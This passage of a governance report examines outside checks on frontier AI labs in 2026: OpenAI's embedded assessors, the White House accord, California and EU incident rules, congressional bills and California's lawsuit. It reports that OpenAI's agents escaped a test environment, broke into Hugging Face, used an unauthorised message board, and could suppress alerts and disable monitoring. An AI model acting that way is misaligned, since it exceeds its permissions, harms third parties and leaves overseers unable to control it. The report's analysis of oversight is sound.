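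Members of a self-appointing board can also become entrenched. Anthropic's trustees choose one another without term limits, and the founders helped select the first ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' special share raises the same concern. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Protecting founders from shareholders has evidently not been bad for investors on average, though the founders who could demand such protection may already have had the most promising companies. Share prices are very weak evidence of whether those founders were careful with other people's safety.

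A company can limit the damage from a mistaken board without taking away the board's power. It could let its safety committee halt any launch for 30 days by a simple majority, as long as the committee gives staff a written reason and hears the chief executive's reply. To extend the halt, two-thirds of the committee would have to agree after hearing from an outside expert whom management did not choose. If the committee halted Heron by mistake, customers would get the new version a month late, whereas without a halt attackers could start using the trick on launch day.

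## Auditors, regulators and courts as outside checks

A lab can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause, and its owners can eventually replace most of the people who enforce that policy. A lab that has missed warnings is also a poor judge of whether it has fixed the problem, so it may need checks that it can't remove.

To judge an outside check on an AI lab, it helps to ask what the checker can see, who pays it, what it may publish and what it can stop. An inspector who can block a launch will rarely do so after seeing only the lab's own summary. An assessor who sees everything but can't publish or stop anything can only give advice, which the lab can ignore.

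The table applies these questions to the main outside checks on OpenAI in December 2026.

| Check | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Varies; one takes no fee | Conclusions, after OpenAI's redactions | Nothing directly |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company | Depends on the contract | Nothing |
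| California and EU regulators | Incident reports; the EU can also demand documents and test models | Taxpayers | Mostly summaries | California can seek fines; the EU can order a model off its market |
| Courts and the Federal Trade Commission | Whatever they can compel the company to hand over | Taxpayers | Most court filings and rulings | Practices that a court finds unlawful |

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

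An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access inside a lab to examine its models and safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks such tests come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which testers can't examine if they receive only the model. Apollo would benefit from more access, but the events of that summer support its argument.

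In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
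| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

METR's part may be the most valuable. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. If METR is examining that run, its report could help outsiders judge whether OpenAI waited for enough evidence.

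This access is much more limited than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

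If this programme had existed in May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, an engineer who thought managers were ignoring the problem could not have discussed it privately with Apollo. An assessor who could read Slack might have found the warning without anyone coming forward. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

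The arrangements for disputes are better. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that disagreements about access or redactions go to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This matters because the committee, unlike the assessors, can halt a release, but it otherwise depends heavily on executives for information.

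Conflicts of interest are harder to rule out. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop assessors from joining a lab soon after assessing it. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should treat it as a skilled contractor rather than an independent judge.

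OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

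The worst restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The public already knows less about these models than about any others, and this restriction means it will also learn the least about them.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which no attacker could use.

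When outside assessors get deeper access, more of their evidence can also be redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but readers then have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR describes as open to several interpretations. A second assessor with the same access could check that reading without making the evidence public.

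### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports name SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord has four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

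The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

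The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but can't judge whether its controls are good enough until the standards are published. The standards matter more than the hiring date because outside auditors, like internal ones, can miss a danger that no rule covers.

An auditor could use simple methods to check compliance with a rule that every run must have a working monitor. If one run in ten lacks a monitor, an auditor who picks 50 runs at random will find at least one unmonitored run more than 99% of the time. The auditor has to choose the runs, because a company that chooses them can leave out the unmonitored ones.

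The accord is weak on the other three questions. The company hires and pays its own auditor, and none of the December deadlines covers publishing the auditor's findings. The auditor can't stop a launch, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. A company can also remove this check by leaving the accord.

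OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting the accord. They are useful, but four teams studying specific alignment questions can't replace an audit of the whole company, which would also check, for example, who can change a network setting and whether alerts reach someone with authority.

### What California and the EU require after an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

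- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

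The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last of these could plausibly have covered it. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to provoke the deception. The law may therefore not have clearly required a report on the best-known failure of frontier AI so far. Legislators could fix this by requiring a report whenever a model breaks into somebody else's systems.

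The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader and faster. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it sets out a way to meet duties that are binding under the EU's AI Act. A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a first report within these times of learning that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
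| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require them to restrict or recall a model. But these rules mainly concern models on the European market, and the models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never intended to release.

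Deadlines like these start when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have helped with the warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI announced the break-in within two days of tracing it to its own agents, faster than either set of rules would have required.

Companies also have a lot of say over what they report. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI investigates an incident's cause and extent, then assesses whether the law requires a report. It "may" hold a retrospective if it thinks one is needed. For models under EU law, the company updates its safety report if an incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It considers at least every six months whether its most capable models need an update, but can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

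### Three bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that only legislation could require them of every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026.

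| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval | No general licence, and no binding federal safety standards | Required before the release of an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
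| Halting power | The government can block dangerous models | The government can refuse approval | The commerce secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders |
| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a big change for FRONTIER. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors of the July version wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That version's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill.

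MONITOR has the simplest rule, which is that a lab can't release its model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be better than secret decisions if the regulator had to publish its reasons. But requiring approval for release doesn't control what a lab does with the model beforehand.

The SAFE AI Act goes further by having evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The liability rule would give companies such as Hugging Face a clearer claim against a developer whose agents attacked them.

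Even this bill has a gap, because requiring companies to test models before staff use them doesn't make the test itself safe. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Evaluators inside the company would have to check the test environment first.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would also take effect too slowly, 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Only five months separated Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview from OpenAI's release of Astra, so the measures could come several generations of models late. The bill is still a discussion draft, although it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

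Congress could create an emergency shutdown power in a separate law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The government has already forced one model offline without such a law, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. A dedicated law could at least require the government to specify the model, the danger and the condition for lifting the order.

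### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The case rests on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta makes several allegations, and no court has ruled on them:

- OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack.
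- It tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or oversight.
- It misled the public about its safety practices.
- It told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 incidents publicly.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its own report describes earlier warnings. The dispute is over what the company knew, whether its conduct was unlawful and whether it deceived anyone. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The figures of 80 and 27 may also not be comparable, since "losing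 control" could mean anything from a blocked connection to a break-in.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against each defendant, which OpenAI would barely notice, but $5 billion if the court counted a million users misled by a false safety promise against each. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than either sum, because the company couldn't remove it by rewriting a policy.

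The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is also investigating. It can compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. An inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the agency may close it without bringing a case.

Subpoenas can reach records that a company would never show an invited assessor, and an investigator doesn't need to be invited back. But companies can resist subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A judge can settle such a dispute, but that may take months.

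Both the lawsuit and the inquiry came after the harm. They can compensate people and force changes, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make other labs more careful, but they can't replace a check that operates while a model is still in training.

### Formal audits, small firms and silence

An audit can become a formality when the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

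No comparable inspectors check AI auditors yet, and even an assessor that takes no fee, such as METR, may worry that labs won't invite it back. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and charging the lab for the work. Meanwhile, every auditor could report what access it requested and what the lab refused, as Transluce has promised to do.

Rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on size. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of that revenue on them, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Large companies may also help write rules that suit them, and the six signatories of the accord had a say in their own deadlines. The July version of FRONTIER dealt with the cost by varying its requirements with the developer's size.

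That helps small firms, but a small lab could still build a dangerous model, especially by improving another developer's published model. It would be safer to base the strictest duties on what a model can do and the simpler ones on the company's size. A start-up whose model can break into hardened systems should have to pass the same security tests as OpenAI, perhaps with public money to pay for them.

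The objection about disclosure is the most serious, because every other check depends on information. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published reports, including one about internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to publish less, and also to promise less, since a company can't easily mislead people about safeguards it never claimed to have. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so publishing less is legally risky too.

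Aviation offers a partial model for incident reporting. American pilots can report a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA. If the mistake was unintentional and they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't penalise them. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for incidents that a lab reports promptly. The lab would still have to compensate victims and could still be penalised for recklessness.

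The penalty for hiding an incident would have to be much larger than what a lab loses by reporting it. If a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will find out, it can expect to lose less by hiding the incident unless the penalty is more than five times the loss from reporting. If assessors with good access raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of a little over twice that loss would be enough.
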